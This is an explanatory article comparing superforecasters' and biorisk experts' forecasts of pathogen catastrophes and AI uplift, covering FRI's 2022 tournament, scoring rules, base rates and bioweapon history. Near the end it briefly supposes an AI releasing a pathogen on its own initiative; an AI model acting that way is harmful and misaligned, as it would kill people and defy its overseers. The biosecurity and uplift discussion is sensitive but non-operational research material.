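# Superforecasters and domain experts on catastrophic biological risk from AI

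## The two kinds of forecaster and the events they were asked about

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate short-run forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. A domain expert is someone whom a study recruited for knowledge of its subject, here biology or biosecurity. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has asked both groups about the risk of deadly pathogens and, more recently, about how much AI adds to it. How much the groups disagree depends on the question, and the differences between questions are easy to miss. FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, asked how likely an engineered pathogen was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median biorisk expert said 1% and the median superforecaster 0.01%, according to Williams in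 *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a later survey about human-caused epidemics with over 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the yearly risk of one at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI came to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

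### How people become superforecasters

The label "superforecaster" comes from four forecasting tournaments between university teams, sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research wing. The Good Judgment Project, to which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers belonged, won each year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how thousands of volunteers put probabilities on more than 500 events. The topics included pandemics, changes of leader, negotiations and economic shifts. One early question was who would become president of Russia in 2012. Most of the volunteers were amateurs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* mentions a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer, though everyone needed a bachelor's degree and had to take tests of political knowledge.

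IARPA scored the forecasts with the Brier rule. For each possible outcome, take the gap between the probability given and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), square it, and add up the squares. Zero is perfect, and 2 is the worst score on a yes-or-no question. Suppose someone gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of still being Syria's president at the end of 2016 and a 40% chance of having lost the post. He was still president, so the score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. Had he fallen, it would have been (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.72. (The example comes from Mellers and colleagues, who print half of each figure, which amounts to counting only one of the two outcomes.)

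At the end of each year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters, which meant 60 people after the first year. Any such ranking partly rewards luck, and people who were merely lucky should fall back toward the average the next time. Mellers and colleagues report that the superforecasters stayed accurate year after year and across many topics. But the project had also put them in elite teams with one another, and it found that teams did better than people working alone, so teamwork may explain some of their sustained accuracy.

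Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's work, still recruits top performers from its public forecasting site. Its *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) compares superforecasters with the site's ordinary users. When ordinary users scored about 0.5, the score for a fifty-fifty guess, superforecasters averaged 0.28, equivalent to giving 63% to what actually happened. When ordinary users were completely wrong and scored 2.0, superforecasters averaged 1.22, equivalent to putting 78% on the wrong outcome. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the second figure is not especially flattering, because superforecasters still tend to be wrong when the crowd is badly wrong, though less so.

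The 89 superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament qualified by either receiving the label in the project's 2015 study or finishing at the top of later short-run tournaments run by Good Judgment. For the later survey, FRI invited 22 generalists who had done well in geopolitical tournaments.

Williams says it is an open question whether such a record carries over to questions about 2050 or 2100. One reason for doubt is that the best predictor of accuracy among the habits Mellers and colleagues measured was how often a person revised a forecast, and someone forecasting human extinction gets very little news to revise on. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, similarly note that forecasting tournaments in this field give slow feedback on accuracy, and that good short-run stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Another reason is that the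 subject may be unfamiliar. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) lists past performance "in the same broad domain" first among the factors associated with accuracy in the project. Superforecasters have practised on questions fairly close to whether a government will use a biological weapon, but far from how hard it is to engineer a virus that is both lethal and contagious.

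### What a domain expert can know

Much of what laboratory biologists know is tacit knowledge, which never gets published, so a published method is often not enough to make an experiment work. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes several kinds. One is manual skill, such as using a pipette. Another consists of small adjustments that nobody wrote down but that anyone who knows them could explain. A third is knowledge spread across specialists in different fields, so that no one person has all of it. Sandbrink expects AI assistants to help little with manual skill but thinks they could supply much of the rest. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to produce a working biological weapon even though a virologist with a doctorate led its biological work, which suggests that the lack of tacit knowledge is a real barrier.

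A superforecaster can read about laboratory work but has usually not spent years watching experiments fail. That experience should give specialists an advantage in judging how far a beginner would get with an AI's help. But specialists disagree among themselves about how much tacit knowledge matters, as Parry, Williams and colleagues note in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Laboratory experience is also little help in estimating how many people want to cause an epidemic.

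"Expert" also means something different in each study. The 2022 tournament had 14 biorisk experts, some of them graduate students. FRI recruited them by advertising and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. The later survey had 46 experts, including heads and faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering-biology consortium, attendees of AI-biosecurity workshops and think-tank researchers. Of these, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Parry and colleagues, who surveyed forecasters about a laboratory trial with novices, treated 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists as separate groups.

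### Two ways AI could raise the risk

AI could make a biological disaster more likely by enabling more people to cause one, or it could extend what the most skilled people can do. Sandbrink drew this distinction in 2023 and matched it to two kinds of software. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would mostly increase the number of people capable of causing harm, because they gather scattered knowledge, explain it to non-specialists and help when an experiment goes wrong. Biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data to propose new proteins or other biological agents, would mostly extend what experts can do, possibly enabling them to create pathogens worse than any found in nature. A language model may also let a less skilled person use a design tool.

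In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus without being stopped, and that about 981,000 could if AI coached them well enough in laboratory work and planning. The second figure is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate, with a 90% range from 206,000 to 4.87 million. Righetti also assumes that fewer than one in a million of the people with this ability would try in any year.

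If AI only spreads abilities that some people already have, there may be more attacks or accidents, but the worst need not be worse than what today's specialists could cause. A forecaster who expects this has reason to raise their estimate for epidemics killing 100,000 people, but much less reason to raise their estimate for extinction. A forecaster who expects AI to increase the greatest harm people could cause has reason to raise both.

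Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Sandbrink describes a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to collect worrying information about pandemic pathogens. Since no second group tried the same task using ordinary internet searches, the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added.

Later experiments did include that second group. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review them in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and find more uplift on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. In one study, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with the internet alone. In a laboratory trial with 153 novices, models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect task completion. Uplift should also vary with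 the user. A lone beginner gains information but still has to do the physical work, while a specialist mainly gains speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A state programme may gain the least proportionally, but even a small improvement could matter more there because of its staff and equipment. As for the raised ceiling, Chan and colleagues found no published case of an AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments confirming that it worked.

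### The ladder of outcomes

The studies ask about events of very different sizes. The approximate headcounts below assume a world population of 8 billion.

| Size of event | What counts | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | Use of a bioweapon, or a pathogen escaping from a laboratory | Expected number of events by 2050 (2022 tournament) |
| 100,000 deaths | Use of a bioweapon (2022 tournament); any human-caused epidemic (later surveys) | Expected number of events by 2050 (2022 tournament); probability for the year 2028 (later surveys) |
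| 1% of humanity, about 80 million | A pathogen, engineered or not, killing this share within five years | Probability by 2030, 2050 and 2100 (2022 tournament) |
| 10% of humanity, about 800 million | The same with a higher toll, called a catastrophe | Probability by 2100 (2022 tournament) |
| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | Probability by 2100 (2022 tournament) |

For the same cause and period, any event that meets a higher death threshold also meets the lower ones, so the probability can only fall as the threshold rises. Much of the forecasters' disagreement is about how steeply it falls. One percent of humanity is about 800 times 100,000 people, and there is no standard way to convert an estimate for one threshold into an estimate for the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel on AI gives an idea of the possible drop, though its questions cover every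 kind of harm from AI. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median probability of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by the same year was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

The causes and periods covered also differ. "Human-caused" in the later surveys includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks, whereas the tournament's bioweapon questions exclude accidents. Parry and colleagues also count an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage, even if it kills fewer than 100,000 people. An expected number of events also differs from a probability, because an expected number of 0.5 could mean an even chance of one event or a one-in-four chance of two. For laboratory escapes, the tournament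 allowed fractions of an event, so an outbreak that a panel later judged 30% likely to have begun in a laboratory would count as 0.3.

### Base rates, medians and conditional forecasts

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate. For example, Mellers and colleagues put an American's yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack between 1970 and 2007 at 1 in 3.5 million. The rate depends on the reference class, which is the set of past cases the forecaster chooses to count. Starting from a different year or including other countries would change it. The Good Judgment Project trained its volunteers to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of a case. Human extinction has no past cases, so forecasters have to draw on less severe events or reason about how it might happen.

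Medians are useful because a few extreme answers don't move them much, but they don't show how widely people differ. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median estimate for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but a quarter of the 77 respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a two-hundredfold gap. In a small group, the median can also depend on one person. Only seven biorisk experts completed the survey at the end of the 2022 tournament, so their median of 1% for extinction is in effect the fourth-highest answer.

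A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else is true. The 1.5% in the later survey is the forecast risk in 2028 on the assumption that AI had matched the virologists when tested in early 2026. A person who gives both this figure and the unconditional 0.3% cannot think the condition more than 20% likely (0.3 divided by 1.5), because otherwise the risk from that case alone would exceed 0.3%. Group medians need not obey this limit exactly, but the two figures are consistent with a group in which most people expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The difference between the figures also reflects more than the test result, since a world where AI passes the test early is probably one where AI is advancing quickly in other ways too.

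### From a yearly risk to a risk over decades

Some of these estimates are for a single year and others run to 2100. To convert one into the other, let p be the probability of the event in any one year. The chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − p. If the years are independent and p stays the same, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one event is

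1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.3% and n = 78 (the number of years from 2022 to 2100), this is 1 − 0.997^78, or about 21%. Multiplying 0.3% by 78 gives 23.4%, which overstates the probability because it counts a future with two such events twice.

Teams in the 2022 tournament most often put the historical base rate of epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several noted that this would imply a chance of roughly 20% to 24% by 2100, as Williams records. Most forecasters then gave a lower probability, usually citing modern medicine.

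The formula's weak point is that it holds p constant. A respondent's answer of 0.3% for 2028 doesn't tell us what risk they expect in 2080, and the tournament's own forecasts imply a risk that changes a good deal over time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates yearly risks from the tournament's forecasts for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. The domain experts' medians were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100, which imply average yearly risks of 0.18% up to 2030, 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, and only 0.05% after that. The superforecasters' medians were 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%, which imply an almost constant yearly risk of 0.04%, 0.06% and 0.05% over the same periods. The two groups' forecasts therefore imply the same yearly risk for the second half of the century, and nearly all of their disagreement on this question is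 about the years before 2050.

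## What the 2022 tournament asked about pathogens and what each group answered

In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, applied for money to run the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published personal estimates of the main risks to humanity in *The Precipice*, and COVID-19 had made pandemics a pressing subject. In Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karger recalls finding no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about such risks. The scattered existing estimates defined the risks too differently to be compared, so the organisers spent about six months writing their own definitions.

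### From private forecasts to mixed teams

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports that the participants debated 59 questions. Fourteen concerned biology, ranging from laboratory escapes and state weapons programmes to malaria deaths and new vaccines. Everyone had to answer three of the fourteen and could choose among the rest.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, and FRI encouraged them to write down their reasons. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate online teams, whose members discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, each superforecaster team merged with an expert team, and the two groups could try to persuade each other before everyone forecast again. Finally, participants saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise their own once more.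 Revisions closed on 31 October 2022.

Participants made individual forecasts throughout, but teams also wrote a shared page on each question. Each page included the strongest argument for the team's median, reasons to forecast higher or lower, and any remaining disagreements. These pages are the main record of how participants reasoned.

Clancy reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, though the debate was not always lively. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics. This person said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant doubted that written comment threads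 suited such complicated subjects and would have preferred calls.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

For questions about 2024 and 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) offered prizes for accuracy, payable after those dates. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known by 2025, and the next batch is due in 2030. The total of 172 apparently counts each date separately. A prize paid in 2100 is no use to someone forecasting in 2022, so for dates after 2030 FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer.

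Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why this should encourage honest work. Suppose an organiser splits capable forecasters into two groups that can't see each other's answers, and asks each person to predict the other group's median, with a larger prize for a smaller squared error. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question well and get close to the truth has no better way to predict its median than to research the question too and submit their own best estimate.

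People could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. An answer of zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. They win only if all three give the same number. If all three say zero, none of them has a reason to change, because changing would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that one member of the group always does the work, and everyone believes that careful research leads to the same number, then 500 million is the only answer that can win.

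The argument therefore relies on careful people expecting one another to reach similar conclusions, which is a strong assumption for a subject on which the tournament's two groups ended up a hundredfold apart. The tournament partly avoided this problem by asking participants for their own forecast and, separately, for predictions of the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts, as Hadshar explains in a write-up of the tournament's AI results. Someone with an unusual view could still earn a high score by predicting the other forecasts well. The drawback is that participants had little direct incentive to make their own forecast accurate.

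Private knowledge is also a problem, because a forecaster who has found an important but obscure fact should leave it out when predicting the answers of people who haven't seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams make this unlikely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But the tournament had only 14 biorisk experts, and for a group that size the same calculation gives 23%.

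Karger and colleagues also tested the method on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against the outcome, or to a control group with no accuracy score. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the control group. This supports the method for short-run questions, but it doesn't show whether people who predict their peers well are also good at forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

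The Forecasting Research Institute reports that tournament participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting other superforecasters, and that they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity, which would make the scores a weaker reason to trust the lower probabilities.

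FRI also paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted others' forecasts. It wanted their arguments to improve other people's forecasts as well as their own.

### The 14 biorisk experts

Besides the 89 superforecasters, the tournament had 80 experts, including specialists in AI and nuclear weapons. The 14 biorisk experts included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors and one professor, and some had more than one role. Williams also lists six as working on health security, two each on technology policy, infectious disease forecasting and computational biology, and one each on synthetic biology and bioengineering. Few of them therefore worked in a field centred on altering organisms in a laboratory, where a specialist's unwritten knowledge should help most in judging engineered pathogens.

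The tournament's biorisk experts were probably also more worried about catastrophe than most people in their profession. FRI had recruited partly through the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where existential risk is a common subject. Williams expects them to be more concerned than, for example, people attending the Global Health Security Conference. According to the full tournament report, about 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

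### The questions without written reasons

FRI's main tournament left out the questions about catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity killed) and extinction from pathogens. Hadshar attributes this to FRI's funders, who worried about information hazards (knowledge that could help someone do harm). People defending a high forecast might have worked out and written down ways to cause the disaster.

FRI instead asked these questions in one survey before the tournament and another after it, without asking for reasons. All 89 superforecasters and all 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey. The final one had 73 superforecasters and seven of the 14 biorisk experts, although Williams gives the number of superforecasters as 77 when comparing the results with other estimates.

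So no one can check how an expert arrived at 1% for extinction or how a superforecaster arrived at 0.01%. The nearest arguments are in the team pages on smaller events and how they might happen. Most teams thought technology would allow more people to make or alter dangerous pathogens, and several forecasters thought attack would be easier than defence. They disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus lethal and contagious enough, and about whether anyone who had such a virus would manage to use it.

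Many also doubted that a government or terrorist group would want a contagious weapon, since it is hard to aim and expensive to develop, and other weapons are available. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a biological deterrent, that a few groups might want to kill everyone, and that technology might make such weapons cheaper or more selective.

Williams reports these arguments by team, so it is unclear whether experts and superforecasters favoured different ones. The arguments mostly concern how often attacks will happen and how successful they will be. To estimate the risk of extinction, a forecaster must also judge whether a pathogen that killed hundreds of millions would go on to kill nearly everyone else, including people in remote places. None of the main tournament's pathogen questions covered that step.

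### The medians

The extinction and catastrophe rows below come from the final survey. The other rows come from the last stage of the tournament, after the debates. The experts in every row are biorisk experts, and very few of them answered some of the optional questions. The figures are as Williams reports them.

| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Higher group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
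| Engineered pathogen: extinction | 2100 | 0.01% | 1% | Experts, 100 times |
| Engineered pathogen: at least 10% of humanity killed | 2100 | 0.8% | 3% | Experts, 3.8 times |
| Engineered pathogen: more than 1% killed | 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | Experts, 2.6 times |
| Natural pathogen: extinction | 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% | Experts, 5.6 times |
| Natural pathogen: at least 10% killed | 2100 | 1% | 0.85% | Superforecasters, 1.2 times |
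| Natural pathogen: more than 1% killed | 2100 | 3.63% | 8.14% | Experts, 2.2 times |
| Laboratory escapes killing at least 1,000 (expected number) | 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 | Superforecasters, 1.4 times |
| Bioweapon attacks killing at least 1,000 (expected number) | 2050 | 2 | 3.4 | Experts, 1.7 times |
| Bioweapon attacks killing at least 100,000 (expected number) | 2050 | 0.038 non-state, 0.15 state | 0 non-state, 0 state | Superforecasters |

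"Natural" here means any pathogen that has not been genetically engineered. An attack with an unmodified pathogen, or its escape from a laboratory, would count as natural if it killed enough people. The distinction between engineered and natural pathogens therefore differs from the one in FRI's later surveys, which separate human-caused epidemics from natural ones.

### Where the hundredfold gap comes from

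Most of the hundredfold difference over extinction from engineered pathogens comes from how likely each group thinks a catastrophe is to end in extinction. The experts' probability that such a pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity is 2.6 times the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's probability of a catastrophe, meaning more than 10% of humanity killed, by its probability for the 1% threshold gives a rough idea of how often it expects the smaller event to become a catastrophe. This is about 29% for the experts (3 divided by 10.25) and 20% for the superforecasters (0.8 divided by 4), which multiplies the gap by about 1.5. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives 33% for the experts and 1.25% for the superforecasters, which multiplies the gap by about 27. The three factors, 2.6 × 1.5 × 27, multiply to roughly 100.

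The experts' medians imply that about one engineered catastrophe in three would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' medians imply about one in 80. These ratios are only approximate, because a ratio of two medians need not match what any individual believes, and fewer experts answered the survey than took part in the tournament. Still, they differ by a factor of 27, which is large enough to show that the two groups disagree much more about whether humanity would survive the worst engineered pathogens than about whether somebody will release one.

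The experts thought an engineered pathogen was 100 times as likely as a natural one to cause extinction, while the superforecasters thought it was about six times as likely. The experts also thought an engineered pathogen was much more likely to cause a catastrophe, at 3% against 0.85% for a natural one, but the superforecasters thought a natural pathogen was slightly more likely to do so, at 1% against 0.8%.

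The two groups effectively agree on natural catastrophes. The superforecasters' median is 0.15 percentage points higher, and with only seven experts, a single different answer could have reversed the order. Most teams cited advances in medicine. One team also pointed out that some of the worst epidemics in history, such as smallpox in the Americas, struck populations with no previous exposure, and that in today's connected world a comparable disaster would need a pathogen new to humans everywhere.

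### Smaller events and weapons programmes

The experts expected slightly fewer laboratory escapes than the superforecasters did, although they gave higher answers to some other questions. Both groups expected fewer than one escape by 2050 that would kill at least 1,000 people.

The experts expected two bioweapon attacks on that scale by non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, and 1.4 by states. The superforecasters expected one of each. Both forecasts are well above the historical record. For the twentieth century, that record shows one state that killed this many people with biological weapons, Japan in its war against China, and no suspected case by a non-state actor.

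For attacks killing at least 100,000 people, the order reverses. The experts' median was zero for both state and non-state actors, so at least half of those who answered gave zero. Some may have rounded down, since a person who sees a 5% chance of one attack might answer "none" when asked how many to expect. The superforecasters' medians add up to 0.188 attacks, most of them by states. If attacks occur independently, that implies about a 17% chance of at least one. The experts' zero is hard to reconcile with the 8% chance they gave of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by the same year, unless they had accidents or some other route in mind.

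FRI also asked how many countries would be thought to have a biological weapons programme by 2050. The experts expected 10.5 and the superforecasters expected 7. For individual countries, participants predicted what share of an expert panel would agree that the country had a programme at some time between 2022 and 2050. The biorisk experts' medians were 95% for Russia and 92.5% for North Korea, and the superforecasters gave 80% for both. For the United States, the superforecasters gave 30% and the experts 8.5%.

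### How much weight the smallest numbers can bear

Karger told Rodriguez that researchers do not know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. Most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions where the right probability lies between 20% and 80%. At 0.01%, even the format of the question may affect the answer. In a companion survey of the general public by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), people gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. An FRI employee commenting on the institute's announcement thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Nobody had tested this on either group.

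Williams compares several earlier estimates of extinction from pathogens, which define the outcome differently but range about as widely as the tournament's. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens within the next century at 1 in 30, or about 3.3%, but this category is broader than extinction because it includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave about 2% for extinction by 2100. In 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus gave 0.17% for a fall of more than 95% in the world's population. Pamlin and Armstrong gave 0.01% in 2015. The estimates from the tournament's seven experts fall near the top of this range, and those from its superforecasters fall near the bottom.

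Some practical decisions depend heavily on which group is right. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm, given that it may also enable deadlier pathogens. Excluding extinction, the benefits to health and income outweigh the expected deaths under either group's forecasts. When extinction is included, the experts' forecasts can make faster science harmful overall for anyone who values the long-run future at more than about 100 years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for faster science to be harmful overall.

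### What changed during the tournament

Between the first survey and the final one, both groups cut their estimates of the risk of extinction from natural pathogens by about a factor of ten. The superforecasters made a similar cut for engineered pathogens, while the experts' median rose slightly. The forecasts of catastrophe changed much less. Williams checked whether the many dropouts could explain these shifts and found the same changes among people who completed both surveys.

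The gap over extinction from engineered pathogens widened during the tournament, despite months of contact between the groups. The superforecasters cut their estimate tenfold to 0.01%, and must have started near 0.1%. The experts were already just below 1%, so the groups were roughly ten times apart in June and a hundred times apart by the end. Because nobody had to give reasons, it is impossible to say why the superforecasters lowered their estimate. They may have learned something from debates on related questions, or become more used to writing very small probabilities.

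The fall from 0.1% to 0.01% is compatible with the tournament's best-known result, that hardly anyone changed their mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for sharing good arguments. The fall was tenfold in relative terms but less than a tenth of a percentage point in absolute terms. It was also away from the experts' position, so it is no sign of persuasion.

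### Pathogens from any cause, with or without AI

None of the pathogen questions in the table was about AI. They counted deaths from a pathogen regardless of what had made the disaster possible, so a terrorist attack would count the same with or without a chatbot's help. Participants who expected AI to help attackers should have included that in their forecasts, but readers can't separate that effect from the rest of the forecast. Participants also finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far fewer people had asked a language model for scientific advice.

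FRI asked separately about catastrophe and extinction from AI, and the domain experts for those questions were AI specialists. Their median forecast for catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, compared with 2.13% among superforecasters. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. These figures cover any way AI might cause the deaths. Hadshar notes that bioweapons were among the methods the teams discussed, so the same imagined disaster could have raised a person's forecasts for both AI and engineered pathogens. Adding the two probabilities would therefore count some futures twice.

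Williams suggests that some biorisk experts may also have been thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen on its own initiative when they answered. FRI defined a non-state actor as an individual, group or organisation outside any government, which might not include an AI acting alone. If it doesn't, such a release would count toward the forecasts for engineered pathogens but not as a bioweapon attack.

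## Turning a history without mass-casualty attacks into a probability

Nobody is known to have killed 100,000 people with a biological weapon, though a doubtful story attributes the Black Death to a biological attack. To estimate a base rate for such an attack, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, count the events in it, convert the count into a yearly rate and adjust that rate for later changes. Each step involves judgement, and defensible choices can give estimates that differ more than a hundredfold.

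### The record

Japan carried out the deadliest confirmed attacks, in China during the Second World War. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives an average of 330 casualties for a series of attacks on towns, and about 30,000 deaths for one attack that started a regional outbreak. *The History of Biological Warfare* (Frischknecht) estimates that disease agents and toxins killed several tens of thousands of people in twentieth-century warfare, most of them in these attacks. The whole campaign therefore probably killed fewer than 100,000 people.

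Terrorists have killed far fewer people this way. *Emerging and re-emerging infectious diseases* recounts how the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella in 1984, and how Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to spread botulinum toxin at several sites in Japan in the 1990s. Righetti cites an estimate that Aum spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. Its best-known attack, in the Tokyo subway in 1995, used sarin, a chemical weapon. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people.

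Older and more secretive cases are harder to judge. In 1346, according to the chronicler Gabriele de' Mussi, an army besieging the Crimean port of Caffa deliberately infected the town with plague. Some writers have suggested that this brought the Black Death to Europe, which would make it by far the deadliest biological attack in history. In *Biological Warfare at the 1346 Siege of Caffa*, Wheelis (2002) finds the account plausible but doubts that the attack did much to spread plague, because ships from other Crimean ports and overland caravans probably carried the disease out of the region anyway. In 1763 the British gave Native Americans blankets from smallpox patients. Righetti also lists Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme, which killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s.

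W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University reviewed the literature on such cases. According to *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015), a summary of the review, many of the reported attacks never happened, and little is known about some that did. Carus still concluded that biological agents had been used illicitly more often than many people realise, with fairly limited effects.

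### What to count

Millett and Snyder-Beattie take their figures on terrorism from a 2015 report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which lists 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014. Many were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody, and only the anthrax letters killed anyone. Another count, cited in *From pandemics to preparedness*, has 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also find 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used, or may have used, biological weapons.

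| Events counted | Period | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism incidents, including hoaxes and threats | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1 |
| Terrorist attacks with biological agents | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |
| Known or possible use by states | 1915–2000 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Bioterrorism incidents that killed anyone | 1972–2014 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Biological attacks killing at least 100,000 | 1945–2022 | 0 | 0 |

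The teams in the 2022 tournament disagreed about which of these events to count. Williams reports that some forecasters wanted only confirmed, successful attacks, while others would have included attempts, suspected attacks, or even cases where someone might have used a biological weapon if they could have obtained one. Counting attempts makes sense for someone who expects attacks to become technically easier, since a failed attempt shows that somebody wanted to attack, but counting only successes is closer to the tournament's question.

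Most forecasters counted only events that would have made the answer to the question "yes", which gave a base rate of zero for most of the bioweapon questions. The exception was state attacks killing at least 1,000 people, for which teams usually counted Japan's attacks and sometimes added Caffa and the colonial use of smallpox. Williams reports these results by team, not separately for superforecasters and experts, so they can't confirm the common claim that superforecasters relied on base rates and experts did not.

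When the count is close to zero, one disputed case can change the estimated rate a lot. Suppose a forecaster counts all human-caused epidemics with over 100,000 deaths, including laboratory accidents, and gives COVID-19 a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory. That adds 0.3 of an event to a count since 1945 that might otherwise be zero, or about 0.4% a year.

The length of the record can matter even more. Someone who blames the Black Death on the attack at Caffa counts one event in the 676 years to 2022, or about 0.15% a year. As the next calculation shows, that is lower than the usual estimates from a record that starts in 1945 and contains no such attack.

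### Why zero events does not mean zero probability

The tournament took place 77 years after the end of the Second World War. If the chance of an attack killing 100,000 people had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.99^77, or about 46%. A record without such attacks is therefore compatible with a risk of 1% a year or a risk a thousand times smaller.

A common way to get a single number from such a record is Laplace's rule of succession. It starts from the assumption that, before seeing any data, every yearly probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s years with an attack out of n, the estimate for the next year is

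(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without. With no attacks in 77 years, the estimate is 1/79, or about 1.3% a year.

Another option is the Jeffreys prior, which gives more initial weight to low rates. For the rate of a rare event, it adds half an event to the count, so the estimate is (s + 0.5)/n. With no events in 77 years, that gives 0.5/77, or about 0.65% a year.

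Starting the count in 1972, when states agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, leaves only 50 years without a mass-casualty attack and raises the two estimates to 1.9% and 1%. Starting in 1915 lowers them to 0.9% and 0.5%.

From the 77-year record, Laplace's rule gives about 0.35 expected attacks over the 28 years from 2022 to 2050, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 0.18. The superforecasters' median for attacks by non-state actors was 0.038, about a ninth of the first figure and a fifth of the second. The biorisk experts' median was zero, which neither method can produce.

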